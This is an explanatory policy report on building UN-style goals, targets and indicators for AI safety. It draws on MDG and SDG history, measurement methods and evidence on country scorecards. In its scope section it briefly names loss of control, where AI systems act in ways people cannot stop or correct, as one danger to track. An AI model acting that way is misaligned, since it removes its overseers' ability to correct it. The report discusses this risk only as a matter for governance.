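# Designing global goals, targets and indicators for AI safety

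## What are global goals, targets and indicators?

Global goals are public policy aims that governments adopt together without making them law. Each goal has targets, which state a result to reach and usually a date. Each target has indicators, which measure progress towards it. The United Nations has used global goals to guide development policy twice, first with the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which ran from 2000 to 2015, and since then with the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which run to 2030.

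Governments have no comparable framework for AI safety, but a UN process has begun. An independent scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Such a process could include setting goals with targets and indicators.

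### From a goal to a number

The third SDG is to "ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages". Nobody could say on a given date whether the world had achieved that, so the United Nations' *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals* lists targets under it. Target 3.1, for example, is to reduce the global maternal mortality ratio to below 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. Its two indicators are the ratio itself (3.1.1) and the share of births attended by skilled health staff (3.1.2). In *The Power of Numbers*, Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein (2013) call this arrangement nested: the goal states the moral aim, the target adds a number and a date, and the indicator is the actual statistic.

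The formula for indicator 3.1.1 is short:

maternal mortality ratio = (maternal deaths ÷ live births) × 100,000

A country with 500 maternal deaths and 400,000 live births in a year has a maternal mortality ratio of 125 deaths per 100,000 live births. WHO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) defines a maternal death as the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from any cause that the pregnancy or its treatment produced or worsened, excluding accidents. Dividing by births gives the risk of a single pregnancy, whereas dividing by the number of women of childbearing age would give a figure that also fell whenever women had fewer children. A count of AI accidents raises the same problem, because the total can rise with use even while each use becomes safer.

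Many countries do not register every death or record its cause correctly. UN agencies therefore estimate the share of deaths among women of reproductive age that had maternal causes, multiply it by the total number of deaths in that group, and divide by the number of live births. Where a country has little data, the agencies fill the gap with a statistical model based on income per person, the fertility rate and the share of births with skilled attendance. Indicator 3.1.1 in such a country depends partly on indicator 3.1.2, although the two are listed separately.

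The global estimate for 2020 was 223, with an 80% uncertainty interval from 202 to 255. Reaching 70 by 2030 would require a fall of more than two-thirds. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the custodian agency for this indicator, the international body responsible for its method and for compiling its data. WHO publishes new estimates every two to three years, after sending preliminary ones to each government for comment.

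### How the two sets of goals came about

The MDGs grew out of the Millennium Declaration, a broad statement of values and commitments issued by a UN summit in September 2000. Public attention to the Declaration was fading within months, and the MDGs began as an attempt to revive it. Vandemoortele (2011) recounts in *The MDG Story* how he and Michael Doyle, an adviser to Secretary-General Kofi Annan, assembled experts from the UN agencies, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the aid committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In about six months, the group took eighteen targets word for word from the Declaration, sorted them under eight goals and picked forty-eight indicators. With some exceptions, it kept only targets that already had an agreed indicator and solid data, so it left out the quality of education, the affordability of water, good governance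 and human rights.

The group also had to choose the baseline, the value against which progress is measured. The Declaration called for large cuts by 2015 but was vague about the starting year, because rich and developing countries had disagreed about how ambitious to be. The experts settled on 1990 because earlier UN conferences had used that year and the cuts looked unrealistic in only fifteen years. Maternal mortality, for example, was supposed to fall by three-quarters. That would take a decline of about 8.8% a year if counted from 2000, but only about 5.4% a year if counted from 1990. This seemingly technical choice cut the required pace by more than a third, and ten of the twenty-five years had already passed.

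This is a participant's account, and others differ. Vijge, Biermann and colleagues, in *Governance through Global Goals*, trace the MDGs largely to the OECD's aid committee, while Vandemoortele recalls distancing the new goals from the OECD's earlier ones so that developing countries would accept them. In both accounts, a small group of officials drew up the list. The General Assembly never voted on it separately, but "noted with appreciation" the report that included it as an annex.

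Unlike the MDGs, the SDGs that succeeded them were negotiated by member states themselves, between 2012 and 2015, with wide public consultation. All 193 states adopted them. The 17 goals and 169 targets apply to every country, whereas the MDGs had mostly addressed developing ones. The General Assembly adopted the indicators in July 2017, after the political negotiations had ended, and the United Nations now counts 234 distinct ones.

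States gained ownership of the SDGs, but the goals were somewhat less precise than the MDGs. *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by the UN's expert group on the indicators (IAEG-SDGs), estimates that only about 30% of the SDG targets name an amount to achieve. The MDGs were easy to measure largely because their drafters had left out what was hard to measure. Anyone drafting goals for AI would have to decide how much vagueness to accept in the targets and how much to leave out because it is hard to measure.

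### What "AI safety" covers

AI safety has a narrow and a broad meaning, and the designers of a framework have to choose one before they can write targets. The goals discussed below use the narrow meaning, which covers three dangers: severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks; loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people cannot stop or correct; and failures of critical systems that depend on AI, such as power grids, hospitals and payment networks.

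Global goals, targets and indicators for AI safety mainly concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems built on them, including agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The boundary moves as the technology improves, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, defines the term by capability rather than by a fixed threshold of computing power.

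*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) supports a narrow scope. Governments commissioned the assessment after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition covered. Its categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy, so the report's scope is still wider than the three dangers above.

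Some governments prefer the broad meaning of AI safety, which also covers everyday harms such as discrimination, fraud, invasion of privacy and danger to children. In a foreword to the same assessment, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that AI safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential. Xinhua's list of the UN panel's seven domains includes human rights, democracy, culture and child safety. The broad meaning is a serious alternative because the Bletchley Declaration recognised both kinds of concern, and a universal framework would need the votes of countries that put everyday harms first.

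The choice of scope also affects what can be counted. Maternal deaths are common enough for the maternal mortality ratio to change over a few years. Fraud using AI-generated voices and images is also common, though Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on its frequency remain limited. A catastrophe caused by loss of control has no yearly rate, and the World Internet Conference notes that the conditions that could trigger one are still poorly understood. The case for the narrow scope is that these dangers are the hardest to reverse and the most likely to cross borders, but it leaves out much of the evidence that is easiest to collect.

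### Kinds of indicator

Where harm is hard to count, a framework can measure what governments and companies do about it. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) sorts indicators into three standard types. Its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2011) recommends combining structural indicators of a state's commitments, process indicators of its efforts, and outcome indicators of the results in people's lives. The AI examples in the table are illustrative.

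| Kind of indicator | What it measures | Example from the SDGs | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Whether rules and bodies exist | Whether a country has laws against sex discrimination (5.1.1) | Whether a country requires developers to report serious AI incidents |
| Process | Whether those rules and bodies act | Share of births that skilled health staff attend (3.1.2) | Share of new frontier models that an outside body tested before release |
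| Outcome | Whether harm or risk falls | Maternal mortality ratio (3.1.1) | Hours of hospital or power-grid failure that AI systems caused in a year |

An AI incident, in the first row, is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. The kinds of indicator overlap in practice. For example, SDG indicator 1.5.3 counts the countries that "adopt and implement" a national strategy against disasters, which combines having a strategy and carrying it out in one figure. Structural indicators are the easiest to collect, since a researcher can often find the answer in a published law, and a government can improve them quickly. Testing the assumption that the law reduces harm requires the other two kinds.

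Many of the existing indicators for AI are structural. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026, and found that institutions were fairly strong but testing and accountability were weaker. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study is close to a scorecard, which is a public, regular and comparative rating of countries or companies. It is public, and the World Internet Conference plans to make it annual but warns against reading it as a ranking. A yearly table that graded AI developers on whether they let outsiders test their models would be a full scorecard.

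Baselines for AI are also starting to appear. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. In these documents, developers explain how they will manage the risks of more capable models. If governments wanted every frontier developer to have a framework by 2030, 12 would be the obvious starting value, but it would be a poor one without an agreed count of frontier developers.

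### How goals without legal force are supposed to work

A goal describes a condition to reach by a certain year and leaves the means open, whereas a rule requires or forbids particular actors to do something, with no end date. A government that ignores the SDGs breaks no law, because they were adopted in a General Assembly resolution, which is a recommendation that domestic courts need not apply. *Governing through Goals* (Kanie and Biermann, 2017) still treats the SDGs as a new strategy of government. *Global Governance by Goal-Setting* (Biermann, Kanie and Kim, 2017) identifies its features as an inclusive process for setting the goals, their non-binding status, weak institutions behind them and wide leeway for each state.

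The theory must then explain how an unenforceable text can change policy. A short official list can focus attention, because ministries, donors and journalists can see which problems come first. Vijge and colleagues also expect goals to influence how governments and international bodies divide scarce resources. Comparison with other countries adds pressure. Under the SDGs, governments present Voluntary National Reviews of their own progress, and a poor record can damage their reputation. The reviews can also help domestic supporters of the goals, because a charity or an opposition party can quote the number that a minister accepted abroad. For AI, campaigners might ask why their country still has no body able to test frontier models when its government had signed up to a target for one.

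The remaining route is better data. The global SDG database grew from 330,000 data points in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025, according to the IAEG-SDGs, and statisticians developed international standards for measuring subjects such as violence against children and deaths in conflict. However, the group is reviewing its own work, and a larger database does not prove that any minister acted on the data.

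Fukuda-Parr and colleagues instead distinguish two ways that indicators influence people. An indicator sets a performance standard, which lets people reward those who meet it and punish those who miss it. It also has what they call a knowledge effect, in which the measure comes to replace the idea it was meant to reflect. In much of the debate under the MDGs, poverty came to mean an income below a dollar a day. The goals themselves changed in a similar way. They started in 2001 as a way to harmonise reporting, and by 2005 they had become a plan that countries were to build their own strategies around. If a UN indicator for AI counted published safety frameworks, officials might similarly come to think of a safe developer as one that has published a framework.

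Vandemoortele agrees that the goals were influential because they were simple and measurable, but he blames the distortion on people who read them too literally. On his view, the remedy is to keep the list short and explain its purpose. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues attribute the distortion to quantification itself, which means designers must ask what policies each indicator will encourage, as well as whether the data exist.

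Lawyers and political scientists also disagree about whether global goals' lack of legal force is a weakness. Critics reviewed by Vijge and colleagues argue that officials feel less urgency about a text that no parliament has approved. Defenders reply that states will accept more when they are not bound. For example, the United States was highly hesitant about the SDG on inequality but eventually agreed to it, which Vijge and colleagues think would have been impossible if the goal were binding. The defenders' argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because only a few countries host frontier developers and any of them could stay out of a treaty.

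Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026), in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?*, report that the world is not on track to meet the SDGs by 2030 and that the United States and Argentina have turned against them, though many governments still use them in their policies. Missing the targets would not show that the goals had no influence on governments, since progress might have been slower without them. Vandemoortele, who believes that the MDGs did some good, concedes that nobody can measure their impact precisely, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the UN had never set them.

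## Did the UN's development goals change what governments did?

The MDGs probably changed how rich countries spent their health aid, and this probably led to some of the fall in deaths after 2000. The evidence for effects on most other subjects is weak. The SDGs have so far changed how governments talk more than they have changed laws or budgets.

### No control group

Every UN member state signed up to the goals at once, so researchers cannot compare countries with and without them, as they would compare treated and untreated patients in a drug trial. Comparing keen governments with indifferent ones would not solve the problem, because a government that embraces a health goal may have been planning to improve its health service anyway.

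Researchers therefore compare each country with its own past. They measure how fast an indicator was improving before 2000 and assume that pace would have continued. This projection is the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. If deaths fall below the projection, the gap is the number of "lives saved by acceleration".

Take an invented country with one million births a year, where 100,000 children under five died in 2000. From then on, deaths fall by 4% a year, so about 1,099,000 children die between 2001 and 2015. The projection depends on r, the yearly rate at which deaths were falling before 2000:

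projected deaths in year t = 100,000 × (1 − r)^t, where t is the number of years since 2000

lives saved = total projected deaths − total actual deaths

| Yearly fall in deaths before 2000 (r) | Projected deaths, 2001–2015 | Actual deaths, 2001–2015 | Lives saved by acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,385,000 | 1,099,000 | 286,000 |
| 2% | 1,281,000 | 1,099,000 | 182,000 |
| 3% | 1,186,000 | 1,099,000 | 87,000 |
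| 5% | 1,020,000 | 1,099,000 | −79,000 |

The number of child deaths is the same in every row. An analyst who thinks deaths were falling by 1% a year before the goals will conclude that 286,000 lives were saved, while one who thinks the rate was 5% will conclude that progress slowed and 79,000 more lives were lost.

Real data leave similar room for choice. The main study of this kind, *Change of pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2018), uses two trends. One runs from 1990 to 2000 and includes the unusually slow years after the end of the Cold War. The other runs from 1996 to 2001, when progress had already picked up, making it a harder test. Their 2017 working paper, which gives more detail than the final article, finds that faster progress saved 17.3 million children when measured against the longer trend and 8.8 million against the shorter one.

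The analyst must also decide whether a steady pace means a constant fall in points or in percentages. If child mortality falls from 100 to 96 deaths per 1,000 births in a year, it has fallen by four points and by 4%. Another fourteen years at four points a year would bring it to 40, but at 4% a year it would only reach 54. McArthur and Rasmussen use percentages for deaths, because each further cut tends to need more advanced medicine. Basic vaccines might reduce a rate of 200 to 160, they explain, whereas going from 10 to 8 probably takes specialised care for newborns. Developing countries made their fastest progress in the late 1970s and early 1980s if it is measured in points, but after 2000 if it is measured in percentages.

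Even historical data can change. In 2010, UN statisticians put the developing world's child mortality rate for 2009 at 66 per 1,000 births. By 2015 they had revised that figure to 58.

### What sped up after 2000

McArthur and Rasmussen counted the countries where progress sped up. They also compared countries' average rates of progress before and after 2000, using a t-test to check whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. Finally, they calculated how many lives the faster progress had saved or improved.

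McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that between 20.9 million and 30.3 million more people survived, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. At least 74 million more children finished primary school. Results for hunger, water and sanitation were mixed, and progress on the environmental indicators did not systematically accelerate.

The table gives the share of countries whose progress clearly sped up, according to the working paper. A country counted if its yearly progress rose by at least one percentage point for deaths, or a third of a point for the other indicators.

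| Indicator | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS treatment coverage | 98% | 87% |
| Primary school completion | 73% | 50% |
| Child mortality | 65% | 26% |
| Undernourishment | 60% | 46% |
| Maternal mortality | 54% | 32% |
| Access to an improved water source | 18% | 1% |
| Access to improved sanitation | 18% | 1% |
| Protected land area | 14% | 15% |
| Forest area | 5% | 3% |

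The figure for AIDS treatment is less impressive than it looks. In 2000, only seven developing countries were treating more than 5% of people with HIV, so almost any programme would have counted as an acceleration. The figure for undernourishment does not reflect countries' populations. Progress sped up in many small countries but slowed in several populous ones, and the world ended up with 169 million more undernourished people than the 1990s trend implied.

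These results show that trends in health and primary schooling in poor countries changed during the MDG period, contrary to the common claim that everything continued as before. McArthur and Rasmussen calculate that China and India contributed only about a fifth of the additional lives saved, which contradicts another common claim, that those two countries account for the gains.

However, between 40% and 56% of the working paper's total does not come from comparing trends. The paper counts 8.7 million lives saved from AIDS, an estimate of the deaths that drugs prevented, and 3.1 million from tuberculosis, assuming yearly deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 2001 level. These are reasonable estimates of what treatment achieved, but they do not show that any country departed from its earlier trend.

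The timing also makes it harder to credit the goals. Maternal deaths in low-income countries began to fall faster in the late 1990s, before the MDGs existed. An earlier analysis of 19 indicators looked for the year in which each trend changed and found an improvement after 2000 only in debt relief. McArthur and Rasmussen object that this test is too narrow, because a recovery that starts in 1995 can settle at a much faster pace than before, and later policies may sustain that pace. Their objection is fair, but in making it they give up the claim that the goals started the improvement.

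McArthur and Rasmussen say they do not test whether the goals caused any of this. They are unsure how to represent the goals as a variable in a statistical model. They disclose that from 2002 McArthur managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the Secretary-General on how to achieve the MDGs.

Cha (2017), in *The impact of the worldwide Millennium Development Goals campaign*, goes further and treats the whole gap between a country's projected and actual mortality as the effect of the goals. Egypt's child mortality rate fell from 86 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 44 in 2000 and 21 in 2011, almost exactly as its earlier trend predicted. Senegal's rate fell only from 136 to 130 in the 1990s, then halved to 65 by 2011, when its earlier trend predicted 124. Cha concludes that the campaign worked in Senegal and made little difference in Egypt. But this method compares Senegal only with its own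 earlier trend, so the gap includes the effects of everything else that changed there after 2000.

Cha's comparison is more useful as a warning that we can learn little about whether a target influenced a country from whether the country met it. Egypt cut child mortality by more than the required two-thirds without changing course, while many African countries changed course and still fell short. In McArthur and Rasmussen's data, only 12 of 48 African countries met the child mortality target, yet the region accounted for nearly 80% of the children saved under the stricter count.

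### Economic growth or health programmes?

French (2016), in *Did the Millennium Development Goals Change Trends in Child Mortality?*, accepts that child deaths fell faster after 2000 but attributes this to "a coincidental burst of economic growth". He reasons that if the goals had worked as intended, governments and donors would have expanded health services, and those services would have reduced deaths. He looked for both steps in data on 129 developing countries.

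In a summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, French reports that private health spending, access to clean water and sanitation, and measles vaccination did not rise faster after 2000. Public health spending and vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough did, but he finds that neither reduced child deaths. He finds that income per person did have a clear effect. Its growth sped up and then slowed towards the end of the decade, as did the fall in child mortality.

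This approach has an advantage over extending trends because it examines how the goals were supposed to work. French also found that governments in his sample increased health spending faster after 2000. This counts in favour of the goals because it is a change in what governments did, even if he is right that it did not save children.

His conclusion about deaths is less secure. An average over 129 countries can hide an effect in the poorest ones, where the acceleration happened. Of the 65 low-income countries in McArthur and Rasmussen's sample, 56 reduced child mortality faster after 2000, compared with 38 of the 89 middle-income countries. The list of services in French's summary also omits AIDS drugs and insecticide-treated bed nets, both of which donors expanded greatly in this period.

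Malaria caused about 12% of child deaths in the early 2000s. In 2005 the UN Millennium Project recommended mass distribution of bed nets, and the United States started a large malaria programme. Malaria deaths fell by 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2005 and by 5.6% a year from 2005 to 2013. But McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that the reduction in malaria accounted for only about a tenth of the children saved by faster progress in 2013, so bed nets cannot explain most of the improvement.

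McArthur and Rasmussen reply to the growth argument more generally by asking why, if growth was the main cause, the same growth had such different effects on AIDS deaths, child mortality, schooling and water. Their reply is only partly convincing. Families with more money can buy food and medicine at once, but they cannot build a sewer system, so growth could well reduce child deaths faster than it improves sanitation.

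The growth argument is much weaker for AIDS. The number of people on treatment in developing countries rose more than tenfold between 2005 and 2015, to over 15 million. In South Africa, yearly AIDS deaths fell from a peak of 410,000 to 180,000 by 2015. This took new drugs and organised programmes to deliver them, many of which foreign governments paid for, rather than small rises in family income. French may therefore be right about much of the fall in child deaths, but he does not explain the progress on AIDS, which was the largest change of the period.

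### Where the aid went

Health aid provides the nearest thing to a control group. The MDGs named some health problems, including AIDS, malaria, tuberculosis, and maternal and child deaths, but left out others, such as heart disease and cancer. The same donors funded both groups in the same years, so researchers can compare how funding for each changed.

Dieleman, Schneider and colleagues (2016), in *Development assistance for health*, traced this aid from 1990 to 2015. In the 1990s, aid for the problems that later became MDG priorities grew by an average of $41.6 million a year, and aid for the rest by $46.6 million. From 2000 to 2009 the yearly increases were $290.4 million and $98.6 million. Subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first removes whatever raised all health aid alike:

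(290.4 − 41.6) − (98.6 − 46.6) = 196.8

Each year after 2000, aid for the MDG priorities grew by almost $200 million (in 2015 dollars) more than the comparison would predict. Aid for the two groups had grown at about the same pace before 2000, so it is hard to argue that donors were already turning towards these diseases. The goals and the extra aid could still have had a common cause, such as public alarm about AIDS, and Dieleman and colleagues did not test for causation.

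The shift was large enough to matter in poor countries. In 2013, the governments of low- and middle-income countries spent $765 billion on health, about twenty times what donors gave. But in low-income countries, donors gave 71 cents for every dollar the government spent. Aid could therefore transform health services in the poorest countries and make little difference in richer ones, which fits the pattern of acceleration that McArthur and Rasmussen found.

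The boom in health aid ended before the MDG period did. After the financial crisis, growth dropped from 11.3% a year to 1.2% a year between 2010 and 2015, and aid for MDG priorities no longer grew significantly faster than the rest. Growth slowed even though the targets had not changed and their deadline was closer.

Much of the new money went through organisations with a narrow purpose. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria made its first grants in 2003, and the United States launched its own AIDS treatment programme the same year. The goals may have helped create these programmes, but the programmes also shaped later targets by showing governments what they could promise. Those targets then gave the programmes something to aim for. The original MDG target was to halt and begin to reverse the spread of HIV by 2015, and it did not mention treatment. After the first treatment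 programmes succeeded, governments adopted a target in 2005 of treating everyone who needed it by 2010, which then meant about six million people. In 2011 they set a new target of treating 15 million by 2015.

### Have the SDGs had the same effect?

The SDGs have a weaker record so far. In a 2022 review, 61 scholars assessed more than 3,000 studies of the SDGs' political effects. They looked for changes in how people talk about policy, in laws and policies, and in institutions, such as new departments or committees.

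They found that the goals had mostly affected the language governments used. Governments cited the goals in their plans, and 176 countries had presented national reviews at the UN's annual forum on the SDGs. Some countries set up new units, such as the coordinating bodies in the Netherlands' central agencies. The team found little evidence that governments had moved money towards the goals, apart from some local authorities. New laws were also rare.

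Governments tended to pick the goals that suited policies they already had. Paraguay adopted its development plan for 2030 a year before the SDGs and never merged the two. Four years after the SDGs, South Africa adopted an energy plan under which coal would still provide 59% of its electricity in 2030. The goals were more useful to people outside government. Campaign groups in several countries used them to hold ministers to account, as the theory of goal-setting predicts. But some companies used them to relabel what they were already doing.

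Many of the studies in the review assumed that any policy in line with the SDGs after 2015 was a result of them. That assumption should exaggerate the goals' influence, which makes the review's finding of little influence more credible. However, the review relied mainly on English-language journal articles published before May 2021, and it had little evidence from the poorest countries. Elder (2025) points to another gap by calling for more research on countries' actual SDG policies and budgets. If few people have studied the budgets, the literature will contain few examples of changes in them, whatever governments have done.

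Later work is somewhat more positive. Hickmann and colleagues argue that the SDGs are becoming established in political and administrative systems as well as in debate. Cities and regions are also showing more interest. The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), which tracks the goals, counts 386 local reviews of progress from 48 countries. The yearly number rose from 62 in 2024 to 105 in 2025, according to SDSN's *Government Efforts to Implement the SDGs*. Local authorities in Argentina account for 34 of the reviews, although the national government has turned against the goals. But a city can review its progress without changing its policies, so these figures do not contradict the finding that the goals have mainly affected language.

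Progress towards the targets themselves is slow. The key messages of the United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* cover the 139 targets, out of 169, for which there are trend data:

| Status of the target | Share of targets, 2026 |
|---|---|
| On track or making moderate progress | 36% |
| Moving too slowly | 49% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

The figures a year earlier were almost the same, at 35%, 48% and 18%, according to VOV World's *Five years to go UN sounds alarm on SDG progress*. "Moderate progress" is a generous category, since SDSN expects the world to achieve only 16% of the targets by 2030, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

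These numbers measure the state of the world, not the effect of the goals. For example, the share of the world's population with internet access has risen from 40% to 74% since 2015, but phone companies had commercial reasons to expand access anyway.

Progress by subject is more informative, and the pattern resembles that of the MDGs. New HIV infections and AIDS deaths have each fallen by about a third since 2015, and 134 countries have met the target for child mortality, but none of the gender equality targets is on track. Official aid, which supported the health goals, fell by 23% in 2025, the largest drop on record.

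### Why some goals moved and others did not

The goals that seem to have made a difference had dedicated money behind them. AIDS had the Global Fund and the American programme, and childhood vaccination had Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. By contrast, progress on sanitation hardly sped up in most countries, even though engineers know how to build latrines and sewers and the UN measured how many people had them. McArthur and Rasmussen ask which institutions, if any, were responsible for results in sanitation.

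The successful goals also had known remedies that could be bought and delivered. Donors could pay for drugs, bed nets and vaccines, and governments could build classrooms. The recovery of biodiversity depends instead on farmers, loggers and developers giving up profitable uses of land. Developing countries lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015, and the world missed its 2010 target for slowing the loss of species.

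Measurable results probably also helped. A health minister could count the people on AIDS treatment each year, and governments could raise the target as the count went up. But measurability was not enough on its own, because forest area is also easy to measure. Measurement can also distort the record. Researchers can detect an acceleration only where data exist, and only 36 countries had enough data on extreme poverty. Primary schooling looks like a success partly because the indicator counts children who finish but does not measure what they learned or what happened to secondary schools.

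Money, a remedy and good data mostly occurred together, in health, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Together, they still offer a rough way to sort possible targets for AI safety. One possible target is that every country with frontier AI developers should fund a public body to test those developers' models. This resembles the AIDS treatment target, because a government can pay for such a body and outsiders can check that it exists and how many models it tests. A target to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems is more like the biodiversity target, because experts have not agreed on a remedy and nobody can yet measure the result.

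## When do rankings and scorecards change national policy?

Rankings and scorecards can speed up changes in national law, especially when a bad grade publicly marks a country as a failure and its government can fix the problem quickly. The best evidence comes from laws against human trafficking. There is much less evidence that rankings improve outcomes in practice. The countries that host frontier AI developers would be among the hardest to influence.

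Researchers can often test scorecards better than the UN's goals, because many scorecards cover some countries before others and give them different grades.

### Does a rating lead to a new law?

The US State Department has published a Trafficking in Persons Report every year since 2001. It puts each country in Tier 1 (the best), Tier 2 or Tier 3, and in 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. The first report covered only 79 countries. Until 2009, the department added a country when it had reliable evidence of more than 100 trafficking cases there, so some countries entered the report years after others.

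Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, used this difference to study when countries made trafficking a crime, tracking as many as 160 countries between 2000 and 2011. A law counted only if it banned both sex and labour trafficking, protected men, women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years.

They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how likely a country is to pass the law in a given year if it has not yet done so:

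h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying chance in year t, and x₁ is 1 for a country in the report and 0 otherwise. The other x terms are control variables, such as civil liberties and the share of countries in the region that already had a law. The hazard ratio, exp(b₁), is how many times more likely a country in the report was to act than one outside it.

Kelley and Simmons estimate that a country in the report is 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law in a given year as a similar country outside it. At the higher ratio, if a country outside the report had a 3% chance each year, a similar country in the report would have a chance of almost 12%. Over ten years, their chances would be 26% and 71%. Given the estimate's standard error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 7.5.

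The result would be misleading if the State Department had chosen countries that were about to pass a law anyway. Kelley and Simmons found that whether a country entered the report depended mainly on how much information was available and how serious its trafficking problem was. Its wealth, its trade with the United States and the American aid it received made no difference. The main results also held when they left out EU members, which had to criminalise trafficking under EU rules.

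The main weakness is that the United States did more than publish grades. Its embassies collected information from ministries, police and charities, and its diplomats pressed governments to act, so the ratio probably measures the effect of the whole campaign. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their statistics cannot prove what caused the new laws.

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking provides a weaker test. It rated countries on how cheaply and quickly companies could operate under their regulations, until the Bank ended it in 2021 over manipulated data. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) examined rules for starting a business in 134 countries to see whether reform sped up after 2006, when the Bank first published a full ranking.

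After allowing for the existing trend, the estimated falls were about 2% in the number of procedures and about 5% in the cost, with larger falls implied over time. Both estimates are statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The number of days and the amount of capital that a founder needed showed no clear change.

The Bank ranked all these countries at once, so this test lacks a control group, just as the UN goals do. The Bank had also been publishing some of the data since 2002, and it published lists of the best and worst performers in 2005. Governments may have started to react before 2006, in which case the estimates are too low.

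### Officials who dislike a bad grade

A grade can embarrass the minister or agency responsible for the subject. If so, countries with worse grades should act faster, and for trafficking they mostly did:

| Status in the US trafficking report | Chance of passing a law in a given year, compared with a country outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (best) | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
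| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 (worst) | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The most useful comparison is between Tier 2 and the watch list, because the United States was monitoring both groups. Countries on the watch list were more than two and a half times as likely to act, while the effect of a Tier 2 grade was small and could be due to chance. When a country first fell to the watch list or below, its chance of passing a law roughly doubled by the third year. Governments seem to feel little pressure from a middling grade but a lot from one that clearly means failure. The Tier 1 figure suggests that some governments also act to keep a good grade.

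Officials sometimes confirm this. When the United States took Pakistan off the watch list, Pakistan's Interior Ministry issued a press release crediting its minister and saying the change had improved the country's stature in the world.

Rankings also changed how governments organised their work. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the Doing Business data to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that these countries made 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They also rose about twice as many places for each reform, which suggests that they chose reforms partly for their effect on the ranking. However, governments already keen on reform may have been more likely to set up a committee.

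Choosing reforms this way can still lead to useful work. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, in several countries the agencies that coordinated these reforms later made broader or deeper changes that the ranking did not measure.

A scorecard can have influence even if its maker is not powerful. Publish What You Fund, a small British campaign group, produces the Aid Transparency Index, which grades aid donors on how much they publish about their spending. The political scientists Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver studied the index using statistics and interviews with 465 people involved in aid in seven countries. Weaver reports in Publish What You Fund's *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?* that the index gained significant "symbolic and normative power" over donors. She attributes this to its clear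 benchmarks, its independence and the checking of its ratings with donors and outside reviewers.

Interviews can show that officials cared about the index, but not how much donors would have published without it. Publishing data is also a fairly easy way to improve a grade. Still, the case is encouraging for AI because many donors are rich governments that do not depend on outside funding.

Grades put more pressure on officials who respect the body that issues them. They also work better when a particular ministry is responsible for the result and can improve it before the next grades come out.

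### Voters and campaigners

Opposition parties, journalists and charities can use a poor grade against a government. After the United States put Honduras in Tier 2 in 2004, the newspaper *El Heraldo* urged the government to improve its policies, citing the possible loss of American cooperation and a moral duty.

India shows how large a part a ranking can play in domestic politics. Before the 2014 election, Narendra Modi blamed the governing Congress Party for India's low place in Doing Business. As prime minister, he promised to raise the country from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. His government cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one, and it created a similar ranking of India's states. Before an election in Bihar, his finance minister attacked the state's leader because Bihar had come 21st in that ranking.

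Doshi and colleagues believe that Modi would have been a reformer anyway, and that the ranking mainly influenced which reforms he chose and how he presented them to voters. This is a smaller effect on policy than persuading a reluctant government to act.

Domestic pressure works best when the public already cares about the subject and critics can speak freely. Kelley and Simmons found that countries with weaker civil liberties were less likely to criminalise trafficking, even though the United States was more likely to give them bad grades.

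### Investors and banks

Governments often say they want a better rank to attract investment. It is hard to check whether this works, because a country that improves its rank may also have become a better place to invest.

Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment on 150 American investment professionals. All read the same four economic facts about an unnamed country, based on India. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third received no rank. All the participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to recommend investing there.

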